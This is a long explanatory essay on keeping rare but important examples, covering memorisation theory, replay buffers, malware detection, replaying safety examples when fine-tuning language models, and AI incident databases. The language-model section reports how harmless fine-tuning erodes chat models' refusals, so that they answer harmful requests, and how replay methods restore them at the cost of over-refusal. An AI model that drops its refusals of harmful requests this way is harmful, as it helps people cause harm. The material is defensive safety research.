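In one of Feldman's examples, a dataset has 1,000 records. Half the data comes from 500 subtypes that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 subtypes that each have a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, 184 of the more common subtypes and about 500 of the rarer ones appear exactly once. Memorising one of the 184 helps with one future case in 1,000, while memorising one of the 500 helps with one in a million. If a developer discards all 684, the model loses its only example for about 18% of future cases. Discarding only the 500 would affect almost no future cases, but the developer can't tell from the dataset which they are.

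Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × number of single examples the model gets wrong,

where τ is the average frequency of a subtype that has appeared once:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a subtype's frequency and E is the average over subtypes. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subtype appears exactly once in n examples. In the dataset of 1,000 records, τ is about 0.27/1,000, because 27% of the single examples belong to the more common subtypes.

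Real data often resemble a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. If there are ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a model that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. This added error is negligible if no subtypes have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

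The argument still holds when some labels are wrong. If a subtype has only one example, nothing else in the data contradicts its label, so fitting that label is the best choice as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. The smaller its margin of probability over the next most likely label, the less accuracy a model loses by not fitting it. With two possible labels and a 90% chance that the recorded one is right, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But when a wrong label appears among many correct examples of the same subtype, a model does better to ignore it.

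Feldman's theorem is about fitting data, not choosing what to store. In the Zipf example, about 8,500 of the 50,000 examples are the only ones of their subtype, so a buffer with 50 places couldn't hold them all. The theorem also counts every mistake equally. If a mistake on a one-in-a-million subtype does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistake on a one-in-a-thousand subtype, an example of either is worth the same. An outlier that is useless for average accuracy can therefore be worth keeping for safety.

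### Testing the theory by removing examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They measured the influence of a training example i on a test example j as

P(correct on j, after training with i) − P(correct on j, after training without i).

An example's memorisation score is its influence on itself, or how much training on it raises a network's chance of labelling it correctly. Calculating the scores directly would mean training many networks without each example, which would take millions of networks. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, then estimated each image's influence by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

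They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of those test images, 774 depended strongly on just one training image.

Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. A steep drop there was likely, because Feldman and Zhang had picked those images for their dependence on the removed ones. But the overall loss of 2.5 points is large for removing so few training images, and nearly all of it came from those 888 test images.

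Some of the benefit came from flaws in the dataset. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, and real accidents seldom recur in nearly identical form. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these involved images that looked alike but came from different sets.

The images with high memorisation scores included unusual but correctly labelled images, ambiguous ones and mislabelled ones, so the score alone could not separate them. Measuring influence could identify the useful ones because the test set contained a second example of the same subtype, which a developer with only one record of a failure doesn't have.

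### Combining features seen only once

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that memorised examples can also help a model with combinations it has never seen, if the model adds up the effects of separate features. Suppose a model of braking distance has already learned that rain adds 2 metres and a slope adds 3. In a single record with rain, a slope and worn brakes, the distance increases by 9 metres, so the worn brakes must add 9 − 2 − 3 = 4. If another single record shows that a heavy load adds 5 metres, the model can predict that worn brakes and a heavy load together add 9. It couldn't have separated these two effects if they had only appeared together.

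Zhou and colleagues then trained small networks to add up the labels of three images. Ten unusual characters appeared once each in the training data, and the test combined two of them at a time. The table gives the test loss with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that prevented memorisation.

| How the network handles the three images | Memorisation | No memorisation |
|---|---|---|
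| Separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combines features in one layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then combines features in two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped only the networks that handled each image separately. The test reused the same ten character images, so it measured whether networks could recombine them, not whether they could recognise a new example of a rare character. Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in other ways.

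Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled rare examples can do harm. If the record with worn brakes had wrongly shown an increase of 12 metres, the model would add 7 metres for worn brakes in every later combination.

### What removing outliers gains

*Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) cites an estimate that more than 3% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. At that rate, the stream of a million records would contain 30,000 wrong labels and only 20 failures. If both have equally high losses and a rule keeps the 1,000 records with the highest loss, the buffer will hold an average of

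1,000 × 20 / 30,020 ≈ 0.67 failures

and more than 999 wrong labels. Reservoir sampling would keep only 0.02 failures, but most of what it kept would be correct. An attacker who knew the high-loss rule could also fill the buffer by submitting strange records.

Hurtado, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination*, tested whether removing outliers helps a small replay buffer. Their method, MOE, finds each example's N nearest neighbours among the embeddings and calculates

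H = neighbours with the same label / N.

MOE drops examples whose H is below a threshold and picks at random from the rest. A single failure that looks like many harmless records but has a different label has an H of 0, so MOE drops it. If 20 such failures lie close together and N is 10, each has an H of 1 and stays in the pool. If N is 50, only 19 of each failure's 50 nearest neighbours match it, which gives an H of 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 removes all 20. The choice of N therefore affects how often a failure must happen before MOE stops removing it as noise.

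The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after networks learned each dataset as a series of tasks. The memory held five images per class, except with reservoir sampling, which didn't balance the classes. CORe50 consists of video frames of everyday objects.

| What the memory keeps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images (reservoir sampling) | 22.9 | 15.6 | 24.8 |
| Highest loss | 18.8 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
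| Lowest loss | 20.7 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Nearest the class centre | 24.7 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Random images after MOE removes outliers | 24.7 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Highest H only | 25.3 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Lowest H only | 20.0 | 13.0 | 23.4 |

Keeping the examples with the highest losses did worst on all three datasets. This agrees with the finding that small coresets of hard examples collapsed but recovered when researchers left out the hardest 3%. But on CORe50, keeping only the most typical images did worse than keeping only the least typical ones, probably because the typical images were too similar to each other. With 20 images per class, MOE beat the class-centre rule on CIFAR-10 (37.7% to 34.4%) but trailed it on CIFAR-100 (25.6% to 26.8%).

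### Keeping unusual malware

Antivirus companies have reason to keep examples of old and unusual malware, because attackers can bring back a malicious program that a detector no longer recognizes. Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) call this a retrograde malware attack in *MADAR*. Their method divides the replay budget among malware families, which are groups of programs with similar code, and splits each family's share equally between typical and unusual programs. MADAR finds the unusual ones with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data. An unusual program takes fewer splits to separate from the rest.

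Rahman and colleagues tested two kinds of quota, one proportional to a family's size and one the same for every family. They compared them with random sampling and with iCaRL, an older method that keeps examples near the class centre. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, at identifying the family of Windows programs (from the EMBER dataset) and Android programs (from AndroZoo), with room to replay 100 or 10,000 examples.

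| Method | Windows, 100 | Windows, 10,000 | Android, 100 | Android, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 51.9 | 83.5 | 43.8 | 86.4 |
| iCaRL | 53.9 | 64.6 | 43.6 | 81.5 |
| MADAR, proportional quotas | 68.0 | 83.2 | 59.4 | 86.3 |
| MADAR, equal quotas | 66.4 | 84.8 | 57.3 | 89.8 |

With room for 100 programs in memory, both versions of MADAR did much better than random sampling. With room for 10,000, the version with equal quotas still did better, but the one with proportional quotas did not. Both versions kept the same mix of typical and unusual programs, so the mix by itself seems to have added little at that size. MADAR beat iCaRL throughout, but their training also differs in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of outliers alone.

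When the task was only to tell malware from harmless software, proportional quotas generally did better than equal ones. Rahman and colleagues explain that equal quotas use much of the available memory on small families that add little to overall malware coverage. Detecting a small family raises average accuracy very little, however destructive that family is.

The results also provide little evidence about the rarest malware, because the researchers removed families with fewer than 400 samples from the Windows family test and kept the 100 largest of about 2,900. The budget limited only what the model replayed. MADAR chose those examples from a complete archive of past data, so it could later select an unusual program it had previously left out, which would be impossible if a company had deleted the file.

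### How to tell a failure from noise

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, conclude that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, found a way to partly separate them. They built datasets in which 20% of the images had random labels, 20% were unusual but correctly labelled, and the rest were typical. By the end of ordinary training, the network had similarly low confidence on the randomly labelled and unusual images. When the researchers gave it flipped and cropped versions of the images with the lowest confidence, its confidence rose on the unusual images but stayed low on the mislabelled ones.

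This could help sort a large collection, but unusual images made up a fifth of the data, 10,000 times the share of our 20 failures. The wrong labels were also random, whereas a broken sensor may make the same mistake every time. Flipping an image doesn't add evidence about what happened.

A repeat event is evidence that the first record was a real failure. Among the 30,020 suspicious records, the odds that any one is a real failure are 1 to 1,500. Suppose a real failure has a 50% chance of happening again within a year, and a random fault has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a matching record. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, which raises them to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. The second record has to be independent, because a match from the same broken sensor may be the same fault again. The program also has to keep the first record long enough to find the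 match, and if the failure is fatal, a repeat means another death.

Outside confirmation can come sooner, from a repair log, a hospital record or a second sensor. Rahman and colleagues had such confirmation for the Android malware in their tests, because they included a program as malware only if it had at least four detections on VirusTotal, a scanning service. An unusual program in their data was therefore less likely to be mislabelled, which may be one reason keeping outliers didn't hurt MADAR.

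The remaining option is human review, which would take about 1,000 hours for all 30,020 records at two minutes each. Reviewers could start with the records that might involve serious harm, though neither loss nor distance from the class centre identifies them. Reviewers can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues note that doctors' labels for medical images vary with their experience, so a rare case may need a second opinion before anyone deletes it.

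## Replaying safety examples when language models are fine-tuned

A company that fine-tunes a language model seldom repeats the model's safety training, which may have used many thousands of examples the company has never seen. Instead, it can mix a few hundred safety examples into its fine-tuning data. In experiments, this preserves most refusals on average and can increase them. But the experiments don't show whether it works for every type of harm, and their tests are too small to detect a rare failure.

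### How harmless data weakens refusals

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It lists the steps after brief training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, but still refuses if the same amount of training uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instead.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Datasets of general instructions did the most damage. Training on mathematics or medical questions usually had little effect, but mathematics raised the share in one model by 23 to 35 points.

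One possible cause is that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each original model. This is a simple formula that scores a request as harmful or harmless from the numbers inside the network. They then applied the same formula, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions, and measured

separation = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / standard deviation within the groups.

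At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. There, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. So the information that a request is harmful is still present, but it has less effect on how the answer begins. (A probe can show that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it.)

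This fits earlier work cited by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, which found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Harmless training data consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin an answer helpfully. That can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to math problems are helpful answers too.

Safety training may also be easier to undo than other training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained a language model on a safety task and a general task, in both orders. When questions about social bias came first and school science second, accuracy on the bias questions fell by 43 points. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science questions fell by one point. For small changes to the weights, the increase in loss on the first task is approximately

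½ × Δᵀ H Δ ≤ ½ × ρ × ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the change in the weights, H describes how sharply the loss curves around the old weights, and ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher values of ρ than the general tasks, so the same change to the weights could do more damage. These two tasks involved labelling toxic statements and answering multiple-choice questions, however, not refusing requests.

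When Ung and colleagues retrained on only 5% of the safety task's data, or about 110 of the bias questions, overall accuracy recovered almost completely.

### Attack success and over-refusal

Researchers usually measure refusals with two rates:

attack success rate = harmful prompts the model complies with / harmful prompts tested

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts the model refuses / harmless prompts tested.

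The term "attack success rate" can be misleading, since many of the test prompts are plain requests without any trick. The harmless prompts resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

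### Learning the answer or matching the scores

A replayed safety example can train a model in two ways. The developer can store a good answer and train the model to produce it. Alternatively, the developer can store the original model's output scores, the numbers from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token, and train the new model to match them. The combined loss is

task loss + β × loss on the stored answers + α × mean squared difference from the original scores,

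where β and α set the strength of each signal, and either can be zero.

The difference matters when the original model's behaviour is not good enough. Suppose it begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, and the stored answer begins with "Sorry". Learning the stored answer gives a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36, which keeps falling as the probability of "Sorry" approaches 100%. Matching the original scores gives a loss of zero at 70% and penalises improvement as well as decline. If only the score for "Sorry" changes, raising its probability to 95% gives a loss of 2.2, and lowering it to 40% gives a loss of 0.8.

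### Three tasks in sequence

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the effects of the two signals. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first on completing code, then on summarising German news, and then on answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they added the same 500 safety examples to each. They measured attack success on 240 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and over-refusal on 500 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard and 250 from XSTest. Other language models judged the answers.

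Without replay, attack success ended above its starting level in all six possible orders of the tasks. Mistral's average rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. After training on the science questions, Llama's attack success was only 10.4% when they came first but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

The table compares the signals over three of the orders, in percent. Over-refusal is on OR-Bench-Hard.

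| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Learning stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching original scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both signals | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, learning the stored answers cut attack success to 51.1 points below the original model's rate but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Matching the scores changed attack success by only 5.4 points and over-refusal by only 5.1. Score matching prevented the damage from fine-tuning but preserved most of the original model's harmful compliance.

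Llama already refused most of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, so its refusal rate there had little room to rise. The increase in over-refusal is clearer on XSTest, where learning the stored answers raised the rate from 4.8% to 24.9%. It was 4.5% after matching the scores.

Checking only the new tasks would have missed all of this, because Mistral's average score on the code task was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Measurements inside the network were not a good substitute for testing its behaviour either. On Mistral, learning the stored answers led to far lower attack success than matching the scores, even though learning the answers considerably rotated the internal direction associated with refusal and matching the scores left it almost unchanged.

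The researchers tested Mistral with two task orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts instead of the usual 350 and 150. This lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 and 15 points but raised attack success by 6 and 1 points. They did not vary the total of 500 prompts, so their results don't show how small the memory budget could be.

### Smaller budgets

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They first trained the base version of Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or computer code. They replayed examples from the original safety data, equal in number to 5% of the new dataset, which meant 250 for mathematics or reviews and 500 for code. They didn't set a quota for each type of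 harm.

Matching the original scores on these examples reduced attack success from 66.0% to 0.5% after training on mathematics, from 6.2% to 0.7% after training on reviews, and from 46.4% to 0.5% after training on code. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 22.0% with replay and 24.8% without it.

The same signal had left attack success at 46.7% on Mistral. The results probably differ because Alssum and colleagues had just given their model extensive safety training, so it had good behaviour to preserve. Matching scores helps keep a safe model safe, but it does little for a model that already complies with half of the harmful prompts.

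They also tested customer data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. Replay cut attack success after mathematics training from 76.7% to 2.3%, but raised over-refusal, averaged over three tests, from 1.3% to 14.4%. Another method stored no safety examples and instead kept the network's internal states on the customer's own data close to those of the original network. Its attack success rate was 2.7% and its over-refusal rate was 3.0%. But when a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

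With a tenth of the data harmful, reducing the number of replayed examples had little effect on average:

| Safety examples replayed | Attack success | Chance of including no example of a harm that makes up 1% of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 150 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 61% |

The last column was calculated, not measured in the experiment, and assumes that examples are chosen at random. With 50 examples, a harm with a 1% share is more likely than not to be missing, while average attack success rises by only 1.2 points. The model might still refuse such requests because it learned from other refusals, but we can't tell from an average whether it does.

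### What to do with known failures

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's filter left out harmful prompts that the original model didn't already refuse. This makes sense when the aim is to match the original scores, because replaying a failure would help preserve it. When the model learns stored answers instead, the filter removes the prompts it could learn the most from. Even so, Mistral became far safer overall, so it must have learned to refuse many requests that it used to answer. The average doesn't show whether these included requests involving rare harms that the original model handled badly.

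Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, directly compared leaving failures out with correcting them. Their method is for developers who can't obtain the original safety data, and it has the model generate a replacement:

1. Choose a topic from a list of 38, such as terrorism, self-harm or privacy violation.
2. Tell the model that it refused a request on this topic, ask it to repeat the request, and supply the first words of its reply. The model then completes the request. Do this 512 times for each topic.
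3. Remove requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, nearly identical to another, or off topic.
4. Have the model answer each remaining request, and use a second model to find unsafe answers.
5. Ask the model to refuse the requests it answered unsafely, and store those refusals in place of the unsafe answers.
6. Make the generated examples a tenth of the training data, with equal numbers of corrected failures and other examples if there are enough failures.

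The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama 3, averaged over four test sets and, for the fine-tuned versions, five different tasks.

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.73% |
| No replay | 6.28% |
| Generated examples, no filtering or correction | 5.91% |
| Filtered examples, failures left out | 4.99% |
| Filtered examples, failures corrected | 0.58% |

Leaving out the failures helped only a little, while correcting them made the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. However, some of the benefit of correcting them may come from their larger share of the replay set, which could reach half, although unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data.

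Leaving out failures may have worked much better on Mistral because the training answers came from a different source. In the Llama 3 experiment, the remaining examples contained the model's own answers, so training on them mostly taught it to do what it already did. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used answers from a separate safety dataset, which could teach the model to refuse more firmly than before. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

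Correcting failures mattered much less for OLMo 2, which was already safer. Its share of harmful answers was 0.55% with failures left out and 0.50% with failures corrected. Replaying its original safety data, which its developers have published, gave 0.60%, so the generated examples were an adequate substitute on average. Replaying poor data can be worse than replaying none. When Fang and colleagues replayed examples labelled safe in BeaverTails, a public dataset, Llama 3's share of harmful answers rose to 31.6%.

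More replay didn't always help. After mathematics training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.86% of the prompts in one test set when generated examples made up a tenth of the data, and to 8.07% when they made up three-tenths. The researchers suggest that the larger volume of generated text added noise. They didn't measure over-refusal, so the 0.58% result may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

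The program generates the same number of requests for each topic on its list, which gives uncommon harms some protection. But this doesn't guarantee that any topic's requests will survive filtering, and the list can't target harms that aren't on it. If two requests are nearly identical, the program keeps the one with the lower index, even if the other is more dangerous.

### Choosing refusals across types of harm

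Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the choice of safety examples matters. They first compared four kinds, adding 50 examples at a time: harmful requests with refusals, harmful requests with safe but helpful answers, harmless requests with refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

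Their main method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only those refusals. A language model labels each refusal with one or more types of harm, and the method then picks equally from every type. The pool contained 2,483 safety examples, and the new training data were 20,000 Alpaca instructions. The table compares this method with a random choice from the whole pool. The harm score runs from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm) and was 2.37 with no safety examples.

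| Safety examples added | Harm score: random / selected | Attack success: random / selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 / 2.07 | 50.7% / 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 / 1.19 | 27.4% / 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 14.4% / 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 7.1% / 6.3% |

Selection helped most at 150 examples. With 1,000, the difference from random sampling was within measurement uncertainty, probably because a large random sample contains many refusals of most types. At 150, choosing examples across types without requiring refusals gave a harm score of 1.32, so both parts of the method seem to contribute. Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples.

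Pham and colleagues are unusual in measuring severity, but their average harm score mixes it with frequency. On their 700 test prompts, a score of 0.80 could mean 560 answers with slight harm or 140 with severe harm. The prompts covered 14 types of harm, and their selection method was designed to protect against every type. But the researchers reported a single score for all 14, so the published results don't show whether it did.

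### Results by type of harm

The other replay experiments have the same gap. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 prompts, including requests about cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons, but reported one attack success rate for all of them. Alssum and colleagues averaged their results across three test sets, and Fang and colleagues averaged theirs across four. There appear to be no results from 2026 showing how replay changes a chat model's behaviour on each type of harm, or on a harm that is both rare and severe.

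Some recent work comes close. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), an automated judge checks each answer for violence, malicious code, fraud and several other types of harm, but the reported rate counts an answer as unsafe if it falls into any of them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) ranks prompts by how harmful the model's answers are and, for some models, reports the harm level at the 90th percentile. That can reveal a problem affecting a fifth of the prompts, but not a failure on one prompt in 1,000.

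*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) breaks down results by type of harm for WildGuard, a guard model that checks other models' inputs and outputs. It reports that fine-tuning raised WildGuard's overall attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, and that a defence lowered it to 3.6%. For malware and hacking, the rate rose from 10% to 40% after fine-tuning and fell to 0% with the defence. For physical harm, it was 0% before and after fine-tuning but rose to 10% with the defence. The defence uses a set of safety prompts to determine which changes to the network it should resist, and the paper attributes the increase to the set having too few prompts about physical harm.

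An average would conceal this pattern, although the evidence for it is thin. The percentages are consistent with only 10 or 16 test prompts per type, so a single prompt could account for the entire increase. The defence also doesn't replay examples in the way the other methods do. Still, the proposed remedy is to choose safety prompts separately for each type of harm, which is similar to what Pham and colleagues did.

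In 2024, Ung and colleagues found that a model forgot more about some demographic groups than others. They trained it to recognise toxic statements about 13 groups, then trained it on general questions. Its accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by up to 10 points more than its overall accuracy. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after each of the three general-question tasks, so the differences were probably not just chance. The groups had equal numbers of training examples, so equal quotas alone may not produce equal retention.

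Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released the prompts, answers and verdicts from their experiments, so other researchers could calculate results for each type of harm without training any models. But there are only 240 prompts in total, so the number of prompts for each type would be small.

### What 240 prompts can rule out

Suppose a model refuses all 240 harmful prompts in a test. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

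(1 − p)²⁴⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.24%.

An approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of prompts, which gives 1.25%. A perfect result is therefore compatible with one failure in every 80 harmful requests. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would give about 12,500 harmful answers a day.

| Prompts tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
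|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

After learning stored answers, both models tested by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had an attack success rate of 0.0% on the 520 prompts of another test set, AdvBench. The true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.57%. The result was the same with three task orders, but that doesn't triple the sample, because the prompts were the same each time.

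The bound is weaker for any single type of harm. If the 240 prompts were divided equally among six types, each type would have 40, and 40 refusals out of 40 only show that the failure rate is probably below 7.2%. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Researchers write or collect these prompts in advance, so a test may contain no example of the kind of request that the model would wrongly answer.

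Mistakes by the automated judges add to the uncertainty. An attack success rate of 1.0% on 240 prompts means an average of 2.4 failures. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, two judges disagreed about whether an answer complied in 1.3% of cases, which would be about three answers out of 240. When the measured rate is this low, there can be as many judging errors as real failures.

Fine-tuning can make errors by safety judges more common. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered dangerous requests with a single letter. A widely used judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The researchers also found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change depending on the test set or judge.

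A developer worried about a particular harm can learn more by concentrating the test on it. If people check a model's answers to 300 requests for help with that harm and find that it refused them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is about 1%. The requests have to differ in substance, because 300 rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than the original.

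## Admitting, merging and summarising incident reports

When tests are too small to reveal a rare failure, the first record of it may be a report from someone who saw the harm. Incident databases have limited editing time and reader attention, and a report can be lost at any step from submission to search.

### Submission and admission

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports, when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A failure that no newspaper, court or company mentions is unlikely to be included. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It is more likely to miss harm inside private organisations or in routine administration.

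Even professionals with an official reporting channel don't always use it. At a 2019 hearing on surgical staplers, the transplant surgeon Alexander Krupnick said that after some malfunctions he had chosen to "chew out" the manufacturer's sales representative instead of telling the regulator, MedTech Dive reported.

The editors set a low threshold for harm when admitting reports, so a court filing that lawyers later corrected or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. This keeps many minor failures on record, but editing each one takes time that the editors may also need for a severe failure.

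The 2022 backlog arose because the database accepted only incidents, defined as events of alleged harm or near harm, and many reports described dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. McGregor and colleagues describe at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. These reports stayed in the backlog because the editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. Treating the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment might not have qualified it as an incident either, because the database requires that the AI make a difference to the harm, and human guards might have caused the same harm without it.

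McGregor and colleagues' solution was a second category, the issue, for alleged harms by AI systems that have yet to occur or be detected. They borrowed the distinction from computer security, where people record vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. Their example is a report that slight changes to a street sign can completely fool a machine-learning system. Nobody had crashed, so it wasn't an incident, but someone designing a self-driving car would want to know about it. Readers can search issues alongside incidents.

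This is an improvement for rare and severe failures. If a failure could kill many people, an archive that records it only after it has happened will be too late to help the people in the first event.

### Near misses and uncertain causes

A near miss counts as an incident if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Under the current guide, editors would admit a case where a robot behaved dangerously until a nearby worker cut the power. They would usually reject one where the robot detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed.

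The distinction keeps the workload manageable, but it can hide how much a system relies on its safeguard. Suppose a robot's automatic shutdown works in 99 of every 100 dangerous movements. The archive would usually get no record of those 99, and its first entry might be an injury. The company may have all 100 in its logs, which are a better place for such detail than a public archive with a small staff. But outsiders would not know that the shutdown had already stopped 99 similar movements before the injury.

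Causes are also often uncertain. Editors cannot observe what would have happened without the AI, so they can only judge whether the same harm was probable. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company involved sometimes cannot establish the facts, because its logs recorded too little or were destroyed. Editors can admit an event with words such as "reportedly" and add a note about what is in doubt. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

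That protects the archive from forged evidence and false accusations, but it can also remove a real failure because the proof has disappeared. A less drastic option is to keep the record and state how certain each part of it is. One of the database's classification schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), does this by marking each suggested cause as "known" or "potential". Experts can upgrade or downgrade the label as evidence comes in.

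Paeth and colleagues found three other kinds of ambiguity in the 750 incidents. First, some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The database treats this as one incident, although every family suffered its own harm. Second, some harms affect society without a clear individual victim. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. Third, the same system sometimes fails repeatedly in the same way.

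### The hundredth repeat

Editors attach a second article about the same event to the existing incident, and little is lost because the archive stores the full text of both. A second event is harder to handle. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues introduced the term "variant" for an event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, has the same causes and leads to similar harm. At the checkpoints, the first misidentification would be an incident and each later one would be a variant of it. They proposed numbering variants after the original incident, so the third variant of incident 59 would be AIID:59.3.

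The variant saves labour while leaving each event with an identity of its own, unlike the removal of near-duplicates from a dataset.

The definition also implies an exception for severity. If a driving system dents a car and the same fault later kills a pedestrian, the harms aren't similar, so the death should become a new incident. Under the current guide, editors also usually avoid the variant label if they don't know which system was involved in either event, and they may create a separate incident if merging would obscure a distinct victim, place or official response.

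Repeats are useful as test data as well as for counting. McGregor and colleagues wanted to collect them for this purpose, because a hundred inputs that led to the same kind of harm make a better safety test than one. But the archive can't collect repeats that nobody submits, and a newspaper that covered the first case of a chatbot inventing a legal precedent may not cover the hundredth.

Sources can also merge events before an editor sees them. One database entry, which would count as a single incident, concerns a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues cite it as a case in which the reports group crashes together without a way to tell them apart.

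### Classification and search

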